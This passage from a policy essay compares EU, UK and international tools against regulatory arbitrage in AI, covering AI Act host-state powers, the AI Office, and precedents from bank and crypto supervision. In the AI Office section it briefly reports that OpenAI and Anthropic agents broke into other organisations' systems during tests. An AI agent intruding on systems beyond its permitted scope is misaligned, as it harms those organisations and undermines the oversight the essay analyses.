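Article 82 covers a high-risk system that meets every requirement but still endangers health, safety, fundamental rights or another public interest. Suppose the Lisbon firm corrects its agent so that it is accurate and lets a human review each rejection. Most large employers in one Polish region then start using it. An applicant whom the agent wrongly ranks last at one company is likely to come last at all of them, so even a small error rate could keep some people out of work altogether. The harm comes from so many employers using the same agent, even though each one follows the rules.

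The Polish authority could require the firm to remove this risk by a date it chooses, perhaps by limiting how many employers in one area can rely on the agent. *Article 82* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) would require the firm to correct the agent throughout the EU, and Poland to inform the Commission and other states immediately. The Commission then reviews the measure "without undue delay", but it has no fixed deadline and the other states have no express duty to copy Poland.

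This power is valuable for regulating AI because legislators can't foresee everything a new system might do. The articles compared above give financial hosts no close equivalent, since they all require a breach. However, the power applies only to high-risk systems. A chatbot or a coding agent could be much more dangerous than a recruitment agent and still fall outside the Act's list.

### Systems reserved to the AI Office

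The Polish authority has much less power over the San Francisco developer's own recruitment agent, which the AI Office supervises. The Office could ban the agent in Poland or throughout the EU.

Article 75(1d) requires the Office to notify the Polish authority before restricting or withdrawing the agent in Poland. The Polish authority can't veto that decision, and the notice requirement doesn't help it if the Office takes no action.

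A host state that wants the EU's AI Office to act can send it a request under Article 75(2a). The request must name the company, describe the facts, identify the rules allegedly broken and give well-founded reasons for the suspicion. The Office must take "utmost account" of the request, as the European Commission's copy of the law puts it. Within four months, it must say whether it intends to use its powers and, if not, why not. Even if the Office agrees to act, its investigation may therefore not start until four months after the request.

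The Office doesn't have to investigate even if it has reasonable grounds for suspicion. The first compromise text that governments discussed in the Omnibus negotiations would have required it to open proceedings. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* reports that the next draft made this optional, and the final Article 75a, as published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, still uses the word "may". The Office can therefore concentrate on the worst cases, but a host state can't force it to look at a problem that mostly affects one country. But the Office can use its powers before it formally opens an investigation, so it could act within days.

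Requests must go through a national contact point. In April 2026 the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* listed one for only eight of the 27 member states, and three of those were still provisional. France, Germany and Poland were among the states with none. Some states have probably appointed one since, but the procedure is clearly new to most of them.

The Act doesn't appear to leave national authorities any emergency power over these systems. The Office's exclusive competence has no exception for urgent cases or for the four months in which it considers a request. A state would have to look elsewhere:

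- Its data-protection regulator could use Article 66 of the GDPR, if the agent misused personal data. Italy's block of ChatGPT in 2023 also relied on data-protection law.
- It could enforce the Act against employers who use the agent, unless they belong to the developer's group. This would reduce harm in Poland without removing the agent from sale.
- It could claim that the system threatened national security, which the Act leaves to member states. But the EU's Court of Justice has ruled in other fields that a government can't escape EU law just by invoking national security, so the developer would probably challenge the ban.

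The Office also decides what to do about the model itself, as distinct from products built on it. It can restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer and make the developer's promises legally binding. This is a sensible way to fix a flaw that develops slowly, but it would be a poor response to a model that was already helping criminals break into hospital computer systems.

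### How often hosts have acted

Financial regulators in host states seem to have rarely used their precautionary powers against individual firms, although no EU body regularly publishes a count. One of the clearer cases came from Britain in June 2020, when EU passports still worked there during the Brexit transition. The Financial Conduct Authority stopped four Cypriot brokers from selling CFDs to British customers after social media advertisements used celebrities' names without permission. It also told the brokers to close their customers' positions and return the money.

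National authorities have been more willing to restrict a product than a firm. Under Article 42 of MiFIR, the regulation that accompanies MiFID II, they can ban or limit a financial product in their own country, whoever sells it. They must normally give other authorities a month's notice, but in an emergency they can give 24 hours' notice of a measure lasting up to three months. Most of them used Article 42 to keep limits on CFDs after ESMA's temporary limits ended. Like ESMA, they didn't have to show that a home authority had failed.

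Data-protection regulators have used their emergency power against much larger companies. In July 2023 Norway's regulator temporarily banned Meta from targeting advertisements at Norwegians based on their online behaviour, although Ireland's regulator was Meta's lead authority. Meta did not comply, so from mid-August it faced a fine of a million kroner (about €90,000) a day, which was tiny beside its revenue. The ban lasted three months and had little practical effect in that time. Its main effect came in late October, when the European Data Protection Board decided that Ireland's regulator had to ban the practice in all 30 countries of the European Economic Area. In 2021 Hamburg's regulator had issued a three-month order against Facebook's use of WhatsApp data, but the Board decided that the case was not urgent enough for final measures.

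### France's threat to refuse crypto passports

In September 2025 the French, Italian and Austrian financial regulators said in a joint statement that national authorities were applying MiCA, the EU's new crypto law, very differently. They asked for ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, to supervise the largest crypto firms directly. On the same day the head of the French regulator, Marie-Anne Barbat-Layani, told Reuters that some firms were searching Europe for the authority with the fewest requirements. She said France did not rule out refusing to honour licences from other states, but compared this to using a nuclear weapon and admitted that it would be legally complex and bad for the single market.

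France would have had a weak legal case for refusing entry to a crypto firm, because host states have no say over entry. Under Article 102, France would have needed evidence of irregularities in the firm's own activities, and would then have had to give the home authority a chance to deal with them. The Dutch central bank had faced the same difficulty with Icesave.

France is not known to have carried out the threat. In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving the supervision of crypto firms to ESMA, which was more than the three regulators had asked for. Their statement may have helped, but France does not deserve all the credit. ESMA had already criticised Malta's licensing that July, and the Commission was working on the plan by the end of the summer.

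A credible threat from one large country could still influence a developer. France produces about 16% of the EU's economic output. In the invented market, the lenient route was worth 16 more than the strict one, so a developer certain to lose a country with France's share would gain nothing by choosing the lenient route, even if every other host let the product in. Malta or Estonia alone would be too small to have this effect.

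### Britain's proposed clause

A country outside the single market is not obliged to accept another country's clearance of a product. Britain can ban an American model if Parliament passes a law allowing it, but it may struggle to get information from a developer in San Francisco or make the developer comply.

On 19 October 2026 the British government proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the clause is meant to help the government find out how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Secondary legislation would set out the details after a consultation with industry.

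A critic, Smith (2026), gives a much broader account of the clause in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. Smith writes that the government could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, order them to test their own models and punish them if they refused. If a British energy company used a model, its developer could come under the law as a critical supplier, and this might apply even if the developer had only published the weights and had no contract with the energy company.

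Smith objects that Parliament had very little time to examine such a broad power, and that Britain depends on American and Chinese models that their developers could withhold. The first objection is strong, because the government added the clause late and deferred much of its content. The second is harder to judge. A developer might delay a launch to avoid inspections, but the clause seems to be about investigating and testing models, so it would not necessarily make a developer wait for approval.

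Other parts of the bill would act on British customers instead. *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* (Martin, 2026) describes amendments from August that would let a senior minister order companies in energy, water, transport, health and digital infrastructure to stop buying from a supplier or to disable its products. The minister would not have to name the supplier publicly or send it a copy of the order. Like other rules for local businesses, these powers would be easy to enforce. But a supplier that doesn't know about an order can't correct a mistake in it, and people attacking power stations could still use a model that the stations themselves were banned from using.

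Howse (2026) reported in September, in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*, that ministers were considering going further, with powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious national security risks. The Labour MP Alex Sobel had already proposed an emergency power of this kind in *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, but the Commons had not decided on it by early June.

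The bill was still not law in early December. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to take the bill up again on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of a power to restrict or halt deployment among ten gaps in British law.

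### Speed, information and reach

Most of these powers come from laws about products that cause harm gradually. A broker needs months to mislead thousands of savers, but an agent with access to their accounts could do serious damage in a day. Even the fastest route in the AI Act itself, seven days from an incident report, would be too slow to prevent that. The US government stopped Fable 5 three days after its release, but it had power over the company itself and had helped to test the model beforehand.

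An authority can act quickly only if it already knows what is wrong. National authorities have good access to information about the high-risk systems they supervise. Under the European Commission's *Article 74*, the provider must give them full access to its documentation and its training and testing data, remotely if appropriate. They can also see the source code, but only if they need it to judge whether the system complies and have found other tests insufficient. But the AI Office only has to pass on incident reports about the systems it supervises to the state where the provider or its representative is based, so Polish officials might first learn about a fault in the San Francisco developer's agent from the news.

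A host state's ability to stop a product depends mostly on how people get it. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, it can switch the service off in one country within hours. If the developer refuses, EU authorities can require internet companies to block access to its website, which would stop most customers. Neither measure works for weights that people have already downloaded, because no order can recall them. The British committee expects Chinese models with downloadable weights to spread widely because they are cheap and easy to adopt.

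Host states' powers are therefore most useful against a faulty commercial service, such as a recruitment agent, whose errors build up over weeks. They are weakest against a sudden catastrophe or a model that criminals can copy, which are the main reasons to worry about a lenient approval.

### The case against a free veto

Letting each state block any AI product as soon as it had doubts would be the simplest remedy, but an EU-wide approval would then mean very little. If each of the 27 member states independently had a 5% chance of blocking a given product, the chance that at least one would block it would be 1 − 0.95²⁷, or about 75%. A large developer could afford lawyers in every capital, but the Lisbon firm might give up and sell only in Portugal.

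Some of the blocks would also have little to do with safety. A government might want to protect a local competitor, and officials can be too cautious. When each host state can decide for itself, approvals can come months apart, as they did when Finland accepted Tesla's driver-assistance system months after some other states. Finland may have used the time well, but a software company that replaces its product every few months could hardly sell with such delays.

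Host states' restraint so far is weak evidence against this concern, because they have acted under strict conditions and might block far more products if those conditions were removed. Their restraint does suggest that the current conditions for financial firms discourage even justified action.

The GDPR's time limit is better than an unrestricted veto. A state can act at once, but the measure expires unless other regulators agree to continue it. The AI Act could give national authorities a similar power over systems reserved to the AI Office, for example to suspend a system for two weeks while the Office decides what to do. If a product would earn 100 a year across the invented market's ten equal states, a mistaken two-week suspension in one state would cost the developer about 0.4. A mistaken ban lasting until the Commission's six-month deadline would cost about 5.

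## Central supervisors, substance rules and conditional recognition

Host states can use their emergency powers only after a product has reached their users. Governments can also make jurisdiction shopping less attractive beforehand by giving the approval decision to one central authority, requiring a licensed company to have a real base in its home state, reviewing each other's work, or accepting approvals only from countries with comparable rules.

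### Bank licences and the ECB

Since November 2014 the ECB has made the final decision on granting bank licences in the euro area. A bank still applies to its national authority, which can refuse the application on its own. If the national authority wants to grant the licence, it sends the ECB a draft decision, which takes effect unless the ECB objects within ten working days, or twenty in justified cases. National authorities also have to tell the ECB about each application they receive, so a bank whose application fails in one country can't apply in another without the ECB knowing.

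The ECB directly supervises the largest banks, usually those with more than €30 billion in assets. National authorities supervise the rest day to day, as Malta's did with Pilatus Bank.

In the earlier formula, a single authority makes the compliance cost *C* and the delay *D* the same wherever a company applies, so the company has no reason to pay the moving cost *M*. The authority could still be lenient, and its leniency would then apply everywhere.

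*Supranational Supervision* (Haselmann, Singla and Vig, 2022) measured what changed when the ECB took over supervision by comparing banks that lent to the same company. Banks under the ECB had to hold more capital against those loans than banks under a national supervisor. National supervisors had also been more lenient with larger banks, and the ECB ended this.

The change to ECB supervision made the banks' own risk models less informative and shifted some of the riskiest lending to smaller banks that national authorities still supervised. Companies that depended on the more tightly supervised banks had lower sales, employment and investment.

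In *Banking Supervision, Monetary Policy and Risk-Taking*, Altavilla, Boucinha, Peydró and Smets (2020) found a more favourable result using loan records from 15 national credit registers. Banks supervised by the ECB lent less to very risky firms and more to firms that had kept up their repayments. The researchers attribute this mainly to the ECB's larger and better staff, and less to its distance from national interests.

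Some of the early effects may have come from banks preparing for the change. Fiordelisi, Ricci and Stentella Lopes (2017) found that banks expecting ECB supervision cut their lending beforehand to improve their capital ratios. All these comparisons also partly compare large banks with small ones, and they don't show how many failures the ECB has prevented. But they are good evidence that a central supervisor can apply the same rules more strictly than national supervisors did.

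### Crypto firms and ESMA

In December 2025, the European Commission proposed that ESMA directly supervise every crypto firm licensed in the EU. Member states have since narrowed the proposal. Finance ministers agreed on the main points of their position on 9 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Savings and investments union* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU targets financial overhaul to unify markets and reshape savings into investment* (2026) reports that, under this position, only the most significant cross-border crypto firms would move to ESMA supervision immediately.

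Luxembourg had feared that its regulator, the CSSF, would lose extensive powers to ESMA and that its financial centre would suffer. Its finance minister called the matter politically delicate but accepted the compromise. Tageblatt's *Kapitalmarktunion* (2026) adds that many other states could not support the original proposal, and that only Belgium announced it would abstain on the new one.

On 7 December the European Parliament's economic committee voted 38 to 8 for its own version, which would also limit ESMA's role to significant crypto firms (The Brussels Times' *MEPs back tighter EU-wide market rules, eyeing securities supervision changes* (2026)). Parliament and the governments still have to negotiate the final law.

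The ten-state example would predict Luxembourg's objection, since a small state with a large financial industry has the most to lose from centralisation. The objection may still be right. National officials may know their firms better, and Haselmann and colleagues found that some information about risk was lost when the ECB took over supervision. But if the compromise becomes law, a small crypto firm could still choose a lenient authority, use its passport to grow, and come under ESMA's supervision only once it had many customers.

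### The AI Office's first four months

The EU already has a central supervisor for frontier models, and may get one for crypto firms. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to evaluate models before release, restrict access to them, and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The AI Office has few people to do this. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in late July (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). By comparison, ESMA had asked Cyprus alone to hire 30 to 40 more people for its financial regulator. On 31 July, the Commission announced 38 additional staff for the AI Office (McNeil, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, 2026). Eight think tanks want 160 people working on enforcement by 2030 (AI Founders, *EU AI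 Act má 36 úředníků*, 2026). If staffing explains most of the ECB's success, the AI Office can't expect the same results just because it is a central supervisor.

The law gives the AI Office some ways to supplement its resources when it supervises AI systems. Article 75a, as published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, lets the Office appoint outside experts and auditors, or ask a national authority to investigate on its behalf. The Office can also make a company that broke the rules repay the full cost of enforcement. But it can recover that money only after establishing a violation, whereas the ECB charges every bank an annual fee. An annual fee would be safer for the Office than it was for American bank supervisors, because a developer couldn't take its fees to a competing authority.

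According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. It asked developers how they protect their models, whether they allow independent testing, and how they monitor models after release.

OpenAI and Anthropic received requests after their agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office considered them insufficient, according to Euronews, cited in *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission has also acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report on another incident, in May (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). No fine or restriction appears to have followed by early December.

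The Office may not have the power to punish what happened in those tests. The Commission told Soares that a developer's duties run from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. Some lawyers reply that the Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. If they are right, developers can no longer choose which member state supervises them, but the Act still doesn't cover an experiment in San Francisco that damages a company in Paris.

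### The head-office rule

In response to BCCI's collapse, a 1995 EU directive required a financial firm to have its head office and registered office in the same member state. It also required authorities to refuse a licence if a firm's links with other companies would prevent effective supervision, and auditors to report serious problems directly to supervisors.

The directive's preamble also contained a test of motive, under which authorities should turn away a firm that had clearly chosen its state to evade stricter standards elsewhere. ESMA later applied this test to fund managers.

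The rule would have forced BCCI either to move its managers to Luxembourg or to apply for its main licence in Britain. It would not have stopped Icesave, because Landsbanki was an Icelandic bank with its managers in Reykjavik. It also doesn't stop a broker from putting its real headquarters in Cyprus and finding nearly all its customers elsewhere. The rule ensures that the supervisor can visit the people in charge, but not that it will supervise them well.

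A company can also open a local head office but keep the risk elsewhere. After Brexit, the ECB reviewed 264 trading desks at international banks that had moved business from London to the euro area. About 70% of the desks passed their market risk on to another company in the same group, often outside the EU. The ECB selected 56 desks for further action and wanted the banks to keep traders and risk managers in Europe. The local AI company imagined earlier, with its engineers in San Francisco, would have the same weakness.

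Substance rules raise *M*, the cost of moving. In the invented market, that cost would have to rise from 5 to more than 21 to cancel the advantage of the lenient route.

That calculation assumes the developer is already based in the strict state. A developer from San Francisco has to open a European office whichever state it chooses. If the office costs 21 in every member state, the developer nets 53 from the strict authority and 74 from the lenient one, so it still has a reason to choose the lenient one. For foreign developers, a substance rule is therefore mainly useful because it gives the supervisor people to question and money to seize. A full head-office rule would in effect exclude American developers, since they probably can't move their headquarters.

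### Peer review and colleges

ESMA's peer reviews of Cyprus and Malta show that officials can learn a lot by examining another authority's work. A *supervisory college* brings together the authorities responsible for different parts of one company so they can share information and plan inspections.

Supervisors from Britain, Luxembourg, Spain and Switzerland formed a college of supervisors for BCCI in the late 1980s, and others joined later. The college gave them a fuller picture of the group, but it could not order the group to do anything, and no member became responsible for supervising the whole group. Colleges for banks in the EU now have to try to agree on how much capital a group needs. If they can't, the group's main supervisor decides for the group and each host authority decides for the subsidiaries in its own country.

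Peer reviewers also face the difficulty of judging colleagues who may later judge them. Danske Bank's small Estonian branch handled about €200 billion of payments from 2007 to 2015, many of them suspicious. Staff at the European Banking Authority drafted a finding that the Danish and Estonian supervisors had broken EU law. In April 2019 the agency's board, whose voting members were mostly heads of national authorities, rejected the finding. The agency had found a breach by Malta's anti-money-laundering body the year before, so such findings are possible, but national supervisors have a reason to avoid them.

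The current reform of ESMA addresses this problem. Under the governments' position, a chair and five independent full-time members would make decisions about the firms that ESMA supervises directly. National authorities would keep a separate board for regulation, strategy and the budget. For large asset managers, the Parliament's committee prefers a college led by ESMA.

Peer review mainly affects the licensing authority's incentives, because it makes other states more likely to notice a bad approval. It will deter a lenient authority only if those states can respond, for example by refusing to recognize its approvals until it improves.

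AI sandboxes would be a good place for reviewers to start, because so much of the sandboxes' work is confidential. Reviewers could read the exit reports that companies decline to publish and compare how different authorities treated similar systems. Joint exercises would also help, like the one ESMA launched with national authorities in July 2026 to assess how well crypto firms protect the assets they hold for customers against digital failures (Asset Servicing Times' *ESMA launches CSA on CASPs’ digital operational resilience*).

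### Accepting only equivalent approvals

Under conditional recognition, a state accepts another's approval only if the rules and supervision behind it are good enough. The EU does this in finance through *equivalence decisions*. The European Commission assesses whether a foreign country's rules for a particular activity achieve the same results as the EU's. If they do, firms from that country get specified rights in the EU, or European firms can use their services more easily. By 2019 the Commission had made more than 280 such decisions, covering over 30 countries.

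The condition on recognition affects *s*, the share of the market that an approval opens. A lenient authority that loses recognition has as little to offer a developer as the authority without a passport in the invented market.

The Commission can also withdraw equivalence, as it did in 2019 for the credit-rating rules of Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Canada and Singapore, which had not kept up with stricter EU requirements. The mechanism should work this way, because rules that were strict enough ten years ago may not be now.

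Other decisions have had more to do with politics or dependence. The Commission let equivalence for Swiss stock exchanges expire in June 2019 during a dispute over a wider treaty, although Swiss regulation had not worsened. It has repeatedly extended equivalence for London's clearing houses, most recently until June 2028, because European banks rely on them. A threat to stop recognising American approvals of AI models might be just as hard to carry out if European companies relied on those models.

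It is also easier to judge whether two countries' written rules are equivalent than whether their enforcement is. A foreign official who compared rulebooks would not have noticed the difference in how American state and federal examiners supervised banks. For AI, even comparing the written standards could be difficult. The EU might want to accept an American test of a model's hacking abilities in place of its own, but that test is classified. The Commission would need access to the method and some of the results before it could sensibly rely on the test.

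### Certifying countries

Trager and colleagues proposed a stronger version for AI in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An international organisation would set minimum standards and certify countries, leaving each country to regulate its own developers. Countries that joined would ban imports of goods that contained AI from an uncertified country or were made using such AI. They would also stop exporting AI inputs, such as advanced chips, to uncertified countries.

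A developer that moved to a lenient country would therefore lose both customers and chips. The country would also suffer, so it has a reason to become stricter before any developer arrives. Equivalence decisions don't give a country that reason if it does little business with the EU.

The proposal draws on international bodies that oversee aviation and shipping and combat money laundering. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering, publishes a "grey list" of countries with serious weaknesses in their controls. It put Malta on the list in June 2021 and removed it a year later, after Malta completed an agreed plan of reforms. In an IMF working paper, Kida and Paetzold (2021) estimated that listing reduces a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of its GDP, so a warning can harm a country's economy even without formal sanctions.

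Malta had strong reasons to comply because it is small and depends partly on finance. Most frontier developers are in the United States and China, and an organisation that refused to certify either country would be asking its members to give up a large share of the world's best models. Customs officers would also struggle to tell whether a foreign company had used an uncertified model to design a pump or write its software, especially if the model's weights could be downloaded.

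A smaller agreement may be more realistic. *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance* considers nine policy areas and lists regulatory arbitrage as one of four reasons for countries to act together. It finds strong benefits from international rules on model evaluations, incident monitoring, risk management and the oversight of companies that rent out computing power. The benefits are lower or mixed for chip distribution, which Trager and colleagues would use for enforcement.

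### The proposals of November 2026

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a plan for US law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Frontier developers would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and have evaluators inside their laboratories. The government could block risky training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

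This would limit jurisdiction shopping more than any other November proposal. It would apply to every frontier developer in the United States, and they probably can't leave. It would also cover training and internal use, where host states have little power. But it would not bind Chinese developers, and each month of delay for American companies would make a faster foreign competitor's position more valuable.

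The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November, would change much less. The Next Web's report, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, lists France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among the signatories. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Shared warnings could help host states act sooner, but signing would not stop a developer from looking for a lenient authority.

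Al Jazeera reported that on 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year. The framework could be anything from peer review to the certification that Trager and colleagues want, depending on what governments agree. Finland and Norway already lead an initiative for an international body to monitor AI safety. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, twenty other countries have signed it and the EU supports it, but the US government opposes international regulation. A body that only monitors would have the same weakness as a college, though it could tell governments which authorities to distrust.

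### The price of having one authority

Suppose each authority has a 10% chance of mistakenly approving a dangerous product and a 10% chance of mistakenly refusing a safe one. Suppose also that authorities err independently, and that a developer with a passport can keep applying until one of the ten states approves.

| Arrangement | Dangerous product reaches the whole market | Safe product stays out |
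|---|---|---|
| Passport, with ten authorities to try | 65% | Almost never |
| One central authority | 10% | 10% |
| Two authorities that must both agree | 1% | 19% |

A central authority prevents most bad approvals, but a developer whose safe product is wrongly refused cannot apply elsewhere. Requiring a second approval reduces bad approvals further but nearly doubles the number of safe products refused. These figures exaggerate the differences, because real authorities would often read the same test results from the developer and make the same mistake.

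A company that wanted favourable treatment would also need to win over only one authority. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the largest companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. Amodei's company could afford evaluators and delays more easily than a small competitor. The charge would be weaker if the duties applied only to the few developers at the frontier.

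Regulatory capture would be harder to detect under one authority. Researchers could measure the leniency of American state examiners only because federal examiners inspected the same banks. If the AI Office handled every frontier model alone, there would be no other assessments to compare with its own.

The AI Office could let outside experts or another country's institute separately test some of the models it assesses, then publish how often their findings differed from its own. The Office would keep the final decision, so developers would not need a second approval, but a pattern of unusually lenient assessments would become visible. The Office would have to give the second team access to the model itself, because agreement between two teams that both relied on the developer's report would be weak evidence that their assessments were right.
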